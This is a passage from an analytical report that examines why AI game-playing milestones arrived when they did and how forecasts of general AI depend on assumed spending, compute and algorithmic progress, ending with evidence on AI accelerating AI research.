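Some of that knowledge was very new in 2025. Ataraxos learned only from moves that seemed to make a large difference to the result, a technique Sokota and colleagues credit to another 2025 paper, co-authored by Vinitsky. The technique made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and made the program stronger. By August 2025, Ataraxos was winning 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. If the technique was essential, Stratego had been feasible for only a few months when Ataraxos won. But a developer with a larger budget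 might have succeeded without it.

But Sokota and several collaborators had developed the main ideas behind the necessary methods themselves, in papers published in 2023 and 2024. Their decision to keep working on hidden information helped make Stratego feasible, so when it became feasible depended partly on what researchers chose to study.

### Cheap wins at poker and Generals.io

Researchers had already produced a superhuman poker program with little spending on computing. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They reported that computing its basic strategy took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent. Poker has far less hidden information than Stratego, since an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 arrangements of pieces. The $150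 also excludes years of earlier research, during which Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, a program that beat professionals at the two-player game.

Generals.io, a browser war game with several thousand active players, is a more revealing case. Players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture their opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The project grew out of a master's thesis, according to Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*.

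The program received a reward only for winning or losing. At first it learned nothing, because a program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy base. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two bases only two to six squares apart and increased the distance in stages. Otherwise the method was mostly plain self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, the same algorithm OpenAI had used for Dota 2.

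Generals.io is much simpler than Dota 2, so a well-funded team could probably have beaten the best Generals.io players by 2019. If so, the milestone was within reach for up to seven years before anyone achieved it. Straka and colleagues needed a very fast simulator, but a large laboratory could have written one earlier.

AI won at the easier game seven years after it won at the harder one, apparently because no large laboratory cared about the easier game. If feasibility had determined the order, the easier game should have come first. The comparison is imperfect because a game with a small following has fewer strong players to beat. That also makes a win less impressive, which strengthens the suspicion that prestige affects which games laboratories attempt.

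### Rivalry, publicity and taste

Laboratories picked their games, and sometimes their dates, for reasons that had little to do with how close the problem was to being solved. OpenAI, for example, chose Dota 2 partly because it ran on Linux and had a usable interface.

DeepMind also wanted publicity. Mallaby says it staged the Lee Sedol match with all the media it could find, hoping to outdo the sensation of Kasparov's defeat in 1997. It put up a $1 million prize "just to lift the excitement".

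Hassabis also liked games. He had taught himself Go at Cambridge in the 1990s. The Academy of Achievement lists him as a world team champion at Diplomacy in 2004 and a successful competitor in six seasons of the World Series of Poker. His tastes may help explain why DeepMind chose Go, but they can't explain the timing, because by 2013 he had known the game for well over a decade. Meta was the first to win at Diplomacy, despite Hassabis's interest in the game.

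Money explains the date better. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 and, according to Mallaby, then put nearly a billion dollars a year into its research. Elon Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind and, after failing, helped found OpenAI as a rival in 2015. Without that rivalry, OpenAI might not have existed to take on Dota 2 in 2016.

Takeovers and quarrels may not be entirely independent of technical progress. The advances in neural networks that made Go feasible also made AI companies worth buying. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book mentions that Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Some of the money that paid for AlphaGo therefore probably came because the technology was improving.

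Laboratories can also fail to invest in a goal that is already within reach. The same review argues that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as their size and computing power increase, around 2019 and fell behind for a while. DeepMind had the staff and hardware to act sooner but had a lower opinion of scaling than OpenAI did.

Some laboratories even avoid problems that look close to being solved. According to VideoToBlog's machine-generated summary of a talk by DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, the company's science unit passes over problems that other researchers expect to be solved soon. Google DeepMind likewise says that after AlphaGo it "sought out increasingly complex games".

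OpenAI and Meta said that Dota 2 and Diplomacy had looked hard at the start. Developers that succeed have a reason to exaggerate how hard the game once seemed, but DeepMind published its poor early results at StarCraft II before it had won at that game.

The objection is therefore stronger for decisions to expand a project than for decisions to start one. Two people can begin work on a game because it has an interface or because the founder likes it, but a company considering thousands of processors usually has some results to look at.

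### What would tell the two accounts apart?

The most useful evidence would be a list of everything laboratories seriously attempted, with dates and budgets, including the projects they abandoned. If laboratories chose only problems that were already within reach, few of these attempts should have failed. A list of milestones isn't enough to test this because it leaves out projects like GOG.

Forecasts that laboratories made before committing to a project would also help. The objection would gain support if managers approved projects soon after the estimated odds of success rose, and the reply would gain support if they approved projects with poor odds because a rival was working on something similar. Little such evidence is public. Brockman's 50/50 estimate dates from just before the 2017 match, long after OpenAI had chosen the game.

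Researchers could also compare similar games that received different levels of investment. Generals.io and Dota 2 are a rough example. They could also look for events that changed a laboratory's commitment to a game without changing the game's difficulty. A takeover that suddenly gave one laboratory more money would qualify, as long as the technical progress that brought the game within reach hadn't also caused the takeover.

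The dates give little sign that the methods needed for the four main games were available long before laboratories used them. For Go, the gap was at most about two years. OpenAI started on Dota 2 before the 2017 paper that introduced the learning algorithm it used, and some of the methods needed for StarCraft II and Diplomacy appeared only shortly before those projects or during them. This timing favours the objection if "within reach" means feasible for a team with a very large budget. It doesn't show that the laboratories waited for problems to become solvable, since they may have started early and developed the missing methods themselves.

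## What did forecasts of game milestones assume about effort?

A forecast about a game can be about when a good laboratory could build a winning program, or about when somebody will actually build one. The two dates can be years apart if nobody tries, as probably happened with Generals.io.

Many forecasts don't make clear how much effort they assume. Someone who said in 2014 that an AI victory at Go was ten years away may have thought that the problem would take that long even with much more effort, or only that the few people working on it would need that long.

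### A survey about what laboratories could do

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They invited everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) responded. Each task went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents.

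A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were supposed to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to do so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later round of the survey, includes the full wording.

The survey's definition of feasibility is close to the feasibility date in the model used here, except that the survey sets a time limit. OpenAI took more than two years to beat the Dota 2 champions, and DeepMind took about three to reach Grandmaster at StarCraft II. When those projects began, neither goal was feasible by the survey's definition, unless some other team could have worked much faster. A year before the wins, both were feasible, largely because of the work the laboratories had already done. So even a forecast of what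 could be done assumes something about how much effort people will make beforehand.

Seven of the tasks involved playing games. The medians below are in years from the survey.

| Task | Median forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds: beat the best players on new levels | 3 | Mid-2019 |
| Poker: play well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | Early 2020 |
| StarCraft II: beat the best players at least half the time, using only video of the screen | 6 | Mid-2022 |
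| Atari: beat novices at half the games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 | Early 2023 |
| Atari: beat professional testers at every game | 8.8 | Early 2025 |
| Any computer game: match a novice after less than ten minutes of play | 12.4 | Late 2028 |
| Go: beat the best players after only as many training games as they have played | 17.6 | Early 2034 |

The survey began seven weeks after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, which is presumably why its Go task limited how many games the AI could train on.

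These medians depend partly on how the question was worded. Some respondents gave the year by which a task would have a given chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance for a given year, and the table combines both groups. Among those who gave years, the median for Go was 8.5 years, which implies the end of 2024 instead of 2034. The method of combining the answers may explain part of that gap, but Grace and colleagues found that wording affected the answers to all their forecasting questions.

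### Scoring "could" by what happened

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts. He counted a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly achieved it, and ten of the 32 tasks met that test. Because the definition of feasible allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, Levermore compared this result with the number of tasks respondents had expected to be feasible by early 2022, about nine.

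Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The survey's median forecasts scored 0.21. If respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

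This method can only err by undercounting feasible tasks, since a public success shows that a task was feasible, but a task nobody tried may have been feasible too. Levermore knew this and called the count of ten probably conservative. When a reader asked how many more tasks the top laboratories could have achieved if they had started a year earlier, Levermore roughly guessed a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two out of four: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, the limited form of Go, and folding laundry. Two more successes would bring the total to 12, and the respondents, who expected nine, would look somewhat too cautious instead of about right.

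Levermore found that, compared with the forecasts, AI had advanced quickly at writing and coding but slowly at games and robotics. AI had achieved only one of the seven game-playing tasks, poker. But OpenAI stopped competing at Dota 2 and DeepMind at StarCraft II in 2019, about halfway through the period assessed. Some of what looks like slow technical progress in games may therefore be due to companies losing interest.

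Whether the StarCraft II milestone had been met depended heavily on the judge. Levermore first marked it as achieved, then reversed the decision after a reader objected that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players under fair conditions. AlphaStar also received its information through a special interface, while the survey specified video of the screen. Another reader replied that a version without speed limits could surely beat anyone, and that somebody could train a network to read the screen. That may well be right, but DeepMind had moved on and had little reason to demonstrate it.

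Questions about general AI run into the same difficulty when the answer depends on somebody running a particular test.

### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a catapult to destroy all the pigs sheltering in structures. The survey's respondents expected programs to master it before any other game on the list. Those who named years gave this a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2022.

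Academics have run an annual Angry Birds competition since at least 2013, with the same goal as the survey task. Ten teams, almost all from universities, entered in 2017. Most of their programs used hand-written rules to pick a target, such as a block that held up a structure. The runner-up built a physics simulation of each level and tried many shots in it before choosing one. The only program based on deep reinforcement learning did reasonably well on levels from the original game but scored nothing on the competition's new levels.

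Afterwards, the four best programs and 45 people played four more new levels. The best program scored 73,540 points and the best person 178,290. All but one of the people beat every program.

Later programs narrowed the gap with human players on some game levels. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes a program that learned to estimate how many points each possible shot would earn. It was competitive with some of the best earlier entries and beat some of its four human opponents on individual levels. But *Hi-Phy* (2021) reports that no program had outperformed people in the annual contest. A blog post, *Angry AI Birds* (2022), quotes the organisers as saying that none of the best programs "comes close to good human players".

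A separate test called Phy-Q measures the gap between programs and people on 75 types of Angry Birds level. Random play scores 0 and an average person scores 100. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that no program scored above 14.

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 general-purpose models that can read images as well as text. The models saw a screenshot and chose an angle and power for each shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 14 of 34 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for random shots. The models had particular trouble anticipating how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next bird.

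No program seems to have met the survey's condition for Angry Birds. The 2025 test is a poor guide to what is feasible now, because its models had no training in the game and the best models have since become much stronger. No top laboratory has made the kind of attempt that the definition of feasible describes, and Levermore thought this was the main reason no program had won.

That seems likely. Each shot involves only a few choices, the score gives clear feedback, and software can generate as many new levels as training requires. However, competitors with a clear goal made limited progress for about a decade, and a program can't look ahead as reliably as in Go because it doesn't know the game's physics exactly. But small teams had also stalled at Go shortly before AlphaGo, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what a large team could do.

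### Go with a human's share of games

The limited Go task poses a harder technical problem. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million. The version that beat Fan Hui trained on over three times Lee's total in games played by humans, and its value network used another 30 million games. To meet the task's limit on training games, a program would have to learn several hundred times as much from each game as that version did.

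Go programmers have had little reason to try training a program on only 50,000 games. Computers can easily play games against themselves, so developers try to reduce computing power rather than the number of games, as Wu did with KataGo. A programmer who kept to 50,000 games would probably end up with a weaker program and gain nothing in a tournament. The benefit would be mainly scientific, since a method that learned Go from so few games might also help where data is scarce.

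The rules would also need to be more precise. Professionals learn from other people's games as well as their own, so it isn't obvious that 50,000 games is the right limit. It's unclear, too, whether a language model that had read Go books would qualify.

Levermore judged this task unachieved in 2023, and no program seems to have achieved it since. The survey's combined median was 2034, so the forecast hasn't yet failed. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked again about all 32 tasks, whether or not AI had already achieved them. Respondents expected none of the game-playing tasks to take more than ten years.

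Levermore scores both the Go and Angry Birds milestones as "false", but for different reasons. The Angry Birds milestone has probably gone unmet only because no one has seriously tried, while a serious attempt at the Go milestone might well fail.

### Atari forecasts and the computing behind them

A forecaster can avoid judging what is feasible by predicting published results, but the forecast then depends on how much effort people put in, as Brundage found with Atari games.

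In January 2017, he made three forecasts by extending the trends in past scores by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the median score would be between 300 and 500% of a human tester's, a 60% chance that it would be between 400 and 500%, and a 60% chance that the best mean score would be between 1,500 and 4,000%.

All three forecasts came true, but only because he allowed extra resources. The median forecast depended on Ape-X's computing power, and the mean forecast on somewhat more training data than usual. Bellemare thought all three would have failed if every system had used the same amount of computing, and he saw such comparisons as partly measuring "the availability of resources to AI researchers". He added that getting these methods to work on large distributed systems had some value in itself.

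The choice makes a big difference to how good a forecaster Brundage appears to be. His published Brier score for 2017 was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have earned by always saying 50%. Marking the three Atari forecasts as false raises it to 0.31. (His calculation includes one forecast that he had meant to leave out. Without it, the two scores are 0.21 and 0.30.)

Brundage found that his forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a research area was. But the Atari trend continued partly because somebody used much more computing power, and he could not have known from the trend whether anyone would.

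His StarCraft forecasts also depended on which developers were trying. He gave a 60% chance that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of the 2017 academic tournament, and the best such program came fourth. He also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, but DeepMind didn't announce it until January, so on New Year's Day the milestone would still have seemed unmet.

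### Splitting the forecast into three parts

A forecaster can deal with these problems by estimating three things separately: the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt, the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and how long success takes. For each year in which an attempt might start, the chance of a win by the deadline is

P(attempt starts that year) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(success comes before the deadline, given that it comes at all)

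Adding up the results for every possible starting year gives the total.

Suppose that no laboratory is working on a particular video game, and a forecaster is asked whether a program will beat the best players within five years. The forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance that a laboratory starts a serious project at the beginning of each year, with at most one project over the five years, so the chance of any attempt is 40%. Such a project has a 75% chance of eventually succeeding. Of the projects that succeed, 20% do so within one year, 60% within two, 90% within three, and all within four.

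| Project starts in | Chance of starting | Years left | Successes that come in time | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8% | 5 | 100% | 6.0% |
| Year 2 | 8% | 4 | 100% | 6.0% |
| Year 3 | 8% | 3 | 90% | 5.4% |
| Year 4 | 8% | 2 | 60% | 3.6% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| Total | 40% | | | 22.2% |

The chance of a win within five years is therefore about 22%. If a laboratory announced today that it was starting, the figure would rise to 75%, even though the technology would be the same. The chance that a laboratory starting today would win within a year, which is roughly the question in the 2016 survey, is 75% × 20%, or 15%. A forecaster could give any of these three figures while holding the same beliefs about the game.

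The example also shows that when nobody wins, the usual reason is that nobody tried, rather than that the game was too hard. There is a 78% chance that nobody wins within the five years and a 60% chance that nobody even starts. So if nobody wins, there is about a 77% chance that nobody tried.

In practice, the three parts aren't independent, because laboratories prefer projects they expect to succeed. Methods also improve, so a project that starts in year 5 should have better odds than one that starts in year 1. The example ignores both points.

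Even rough probabilities would make a forecaster's assumptions easier to see. Before AlphaGo, some experts said that a concerted effort by Google could speed up progress at Go, but they gave no probability that anybody would make one. For Angry Birds today, the forecast depends mostly on that probability, so news that a large laboratory had assigned a team to the game should change the forecast a great deal. The same news about the limited form of Go should change the forecast less, because it would still be unclear whether anyone can teach a program to play that well from so few games.

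## How do forecasts of general AI account for spending, and what if it slows?

Go research attracted so little money before 2014 that a company could change the field by assigning a dozen researchers to it. By contrast, general AI, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, is already the main goal of some of the world's richest companies, and they have many competitors. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea.

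Under the model this report applies to games, the commitment date for general AI has already passed. Laboratories are already trying to build it, so none can remove the slack by deciding to start. But the feasibility date depends on the budget, and AI companies have been increasing their budgets several-fold a year. Forecasters have to guess how long these increases will continue and how progress would change if they stopped.

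### Do well-funded fields avoid jumps?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued about this in a long written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Christiano argued that Go was open to a jump because hardly anybody had invested in Go programs. Many useful ideas were still untried, so one serious team could collect several at once. In his view, when many people with a lot of money work on a problem, somebody takes each easy gain soon after it becomes available. The remaining improvements are mostly small compared with what the field has already achieved, so progress looks smooth. Christiano called this the difference between an innovation and an industry. He thought deep learning was already an industry, because companies were raising tens of billions of dollars to scale up well-known methods.

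He expected self-improving AI to follow the same pattern. An AI that could transform itself in two hours would come years after one that needed two years to do it, so people would have some warning.

Yudkowsky doubted that investors notice opportunities so reliably. Stock markets have far more participants than AI research, and almost anyone can trade, yet by his account they reacted late to Covid and to the American mortgage crisis. He also suspected that people who like smooth graphs choose measures that happen to be smooth. World economic output is one such measure, because it adds up so many unrelated activities that a jump in any one barely shows.

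He also expected AI to have a limited economic impact until it crossed a threshold, and compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. Human ancestors changed gradually, but their situation changed much faster once they could increase their own food supply. He argued that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism gives you nowhere near 95% of the effect.

Christiano replied that the early aeroplane needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered, and that by then aviation had become an industry. The atomic bomb was about the most extreme case he could think of, but even that came from a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

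A reader of the exchange raised a different objection, that Christiano's argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Start-ups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed. A small team with a new method may be in a crowded field if the field is defined broadly but alone if it is defined narrowly, and after a jump anyone can say that the narrow definition was the relevant one. Christiano replied that such cases exist but account for a very small share of technological progress.

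The game record supports Christiano's view of small fields. AlphaGo was a jump in a small field, while chess programs, with decades of commercial competition behind them, improved fairly steadily on standard hardware. The record is much weaker evidence about heavily funded fields, because no game ever became one. Stratego even gives Yudkowsky some support, since a small academic team found better methods than DeepMind had found with a far larger budget. That support is limited, though, because one laboratory's project is hardly a crowded field.

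The record of game victories is more useful for judging jumps that come from spending alone. A company could spend a hundred times as much on a game as anyone had before because earlier budgets were tiny. If the leading developer of general AI already spends $5 billion on training a model, a rival would need $500 billion to outspend it by the same factor, though a jump caused by a new idea wouldn't require that increase in spending.

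### Money, chips and algorithms

Many forecasting models set this dispute aside by assuming that progress is fairly smooth and asking how fast its inputs grow. Their central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in how efficiently algorithms use it:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Doubling the budget doubles the number of operations a company can buy. Finding a method that needs half as many operations for the same result is worth just as much. If spending grows by a factor of m each year, operations per dollar by p and algorithmic efficiency by a, then

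years for a hundredfold rise = ln 100 / ln(m × p × a)

Suppose that each year spending triples, chips deliver 1.35 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about twelvefold a year, and a hundredfold rise takes 1.8 years. If spending stays flat, the same rise takes 3.3 years, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also cost money. If flat spending halved the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year. The hundredfold rise would then take 5.4 years.

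These rates are illustrative, but they are close to estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, excluding DeepMind's two outlying Go programs. That growth reflects both higher spending and cheaper chips, so if the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, spending grows about 3.1-fold. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

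| Scenario | Years to a hundredfold rise, illustrative rates | Years, Epoch AI's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Spending stays flat | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithmic progress halves | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The close match shouldn't inspire much confidence. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 5 to 14 months, so with flat spending the answer ranges from 2.3 to 5.2 years. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about companies' future spending.

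The formula also doesn't show how much effective compute general AI needs. Jones measured how playing strength in Hex rises with compute, but nobody has a similar curve for general AI, so we don't know how much closer a hundredfold rise in effective compute would bring it.

### Willingness to spend as a schedule

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI. She compared the training with several biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and each comparison gave a range. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much compute.

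Cotra made a separate assumption about how much developers would be willing to spend. By default, spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The forecast used this schedule in place of the kind of company decisions that shaped the timing of the game victories.

The assumed growth rate of spending makes a large difference. A rough calculation can treat 1% of American GDP as $200 billion. If spending on a training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, it reaches that level in about 2040 by doubling every two years, or in about 2030 by tripling every year. Two forecasters who agree about brains, chips and algorithms could still disagree by a decade about when the largest affordable training run will arrive.

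A fixed schedule also leaves out how results affect budgets. A developer whose model earns a lot of money can afford a bigger successor, but investors may refuse to pay for one if the model disappoints. OpenAI's requests to Microsoft after the Dendi match were a small example of this.

### A trend that ended before the money did

An earlier forecast shows what can go wrong when people extrapolate from past spending. In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* compared the training compute of the best-known AI systems since AlexNet, the 2012 program that popularised neural networks for image recognition. AlexNet used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero, five years later, used some 300,000 times as much. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, whereas before 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

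Better chips explained part of this, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought the limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also thought it was a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. Brockman told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years.

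DeepMind's spending on Go seems to be only part of the reason for the trend, even though the last point on the line was a Go program. OpenAI's figure for a 2016 translation system, 79 petaflop/s-days, implies almost the same doubling time since AlexNet. But that figure is uncertain, because OpenAI multiplied its first estimate by about 32 to allow for the larger data set behind the commercial version.

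Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the trend in AI compute would become unaffordable. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, and assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. A technology company might spend $20 billion, about as much as Amazon's or Google's whole research budget.

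The calculation also depends on how fast costs grow. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that companies would therefore have to drop out after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips could extend the limit to about ten years.

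There is a small slip in Carey's algebra, which uses the years per tenfold increase where it needs the tenfold increases per year. Done correctly, the calculation is

1 / (1/0.97 − 1/12) = 1.05 years and 1 / (1/0.97 − 1/4) = 1.28 years

This brings the limits forward slightly, to 3.5–4.2 years for a company and 4.5–5.5 years for the government. The difference hardly matters, because the trend ended well before any of these dates.

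When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, the trend implied a model with roughly 500 times AlphaGo Zero's training compute. GPT-3 used 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, according to the estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite. At Carey's prices, a run 500 times the size of AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $5 billion. Google, whose 2017 research budget was $16.6 billion, could have paid for it. The trend stopped far below what companies could afford, apparently because none thought a single model was worth that much.

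This directly affected forecasts of general AI. Carey used the trend to estimate when several possible requirements for general AI would be met, one of which was enough compute to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. By a median estimate, that would take 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached by about the start of 2022. If the largest training runs instead grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3, they would reach it at the end of 2025. Both dates use the same brain estimate, so the four-year difference comes from the assumed growth of compute.

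Carey had warned that the figures were upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less economically useful. The post was not a prediction that growth would continue until the money ran out.

### How much would a slowdown delay?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI milestones. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric devised by the testing organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

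Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute,

Y = F(A · C)

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. To keep A growing at a steady rate, a company has to keep expanding its experiments, and in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the company's research compute, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to that total. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that one is proportional to the other:

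future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires a little over four doublings. That would take about two and a half years at the faster rate and just over five at the slower one.

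Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending up to 2030. Under that forecast, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030. In this projection, a model that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait for them falls in the slow period.

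The evidence for the proportional rule is reasonable but thin. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each combination of family and test, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

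The proportional rule also predicts a much larger slowdown than the simple formula for effective compute. If spending stops growing, training compute rises by a factor of 1.35 a year instead of 4.2, which is about a fifth of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Under the proportional rule, algorithmic progress also falls to a fifth of its old rate, and a hundredfold rise in effective compute takes almost nine years. It takes 3.4 years if algorithms keep improving as before. Much of the disagreement over how badly a spending freeze would slow AI is about whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without ever larger experiments.

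METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects a milder slowdown, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the limits on compute. Whitfill and colleagues allow for little of this offset, because extra researchers don't help in their main model. When they add human labour in an appendix, they get the same result only if labour slows along with compute. They consider this plausible, but a company that could no longer buy enough chips might well hire more people.

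### Can spending keep growing?

OpenAI's forecast was a spending plan, and such plans depend on money from customers and investors. For several years they supplied it at an increasing rate. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic had become a larger share of the total.

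Spending on frontier training runs has been growing about 3.1-fold a year on Epoch AI's rates, no faster than this revenue. If that continues, companies can pay for larger runs without spending a larger share of their revenue on them. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it earns most of the combined revenue. If it can't, and combined revenue growth falls below threefold a year, companies will have to raise more from investors or let their spending grow more slowly.

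By early November 2026, Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company submits before it first sells shares to the public, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Selling shares can pay for more computing, but the amount raised depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can change even when the technology doesn't.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers in September 2026 to coordinate a slower pace. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify, which could make it useful for enforcing an agreement. A deliberate slowdown is harder to forecast than a chip shortage because a few executives could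 agree to it, or abandon it, within weeks.

### When AI does part of the research

All of these models treat human and machine effort as separate inputs. OpenAI's Dota 2 project needed both engineers and processor cores, and the cores couldn't do the engineers' work. Computers have since begun to do some of that kind of work.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but didn't work fully autonomously on any of it. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal research platform at any one time.

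Anthropic measured this on a scale from Epoch AI and had its own models do the rating. The scale apparently comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. Epoch AI calls the list a best first attempt and says it may have missed some tasks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants to show the public what is happening inside AI developers. The trend is probably more informative than the exact percentage, which could change considerably with a different task list or rater.

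If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35 times. The true gain could be much larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking what Claude has done.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure AI's overall effect on the pace of model development at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By those estimates, the pace without AI's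 help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Outsiders can check the published benchmark figures but largely have to trust METR on how much of the change is due to AI.

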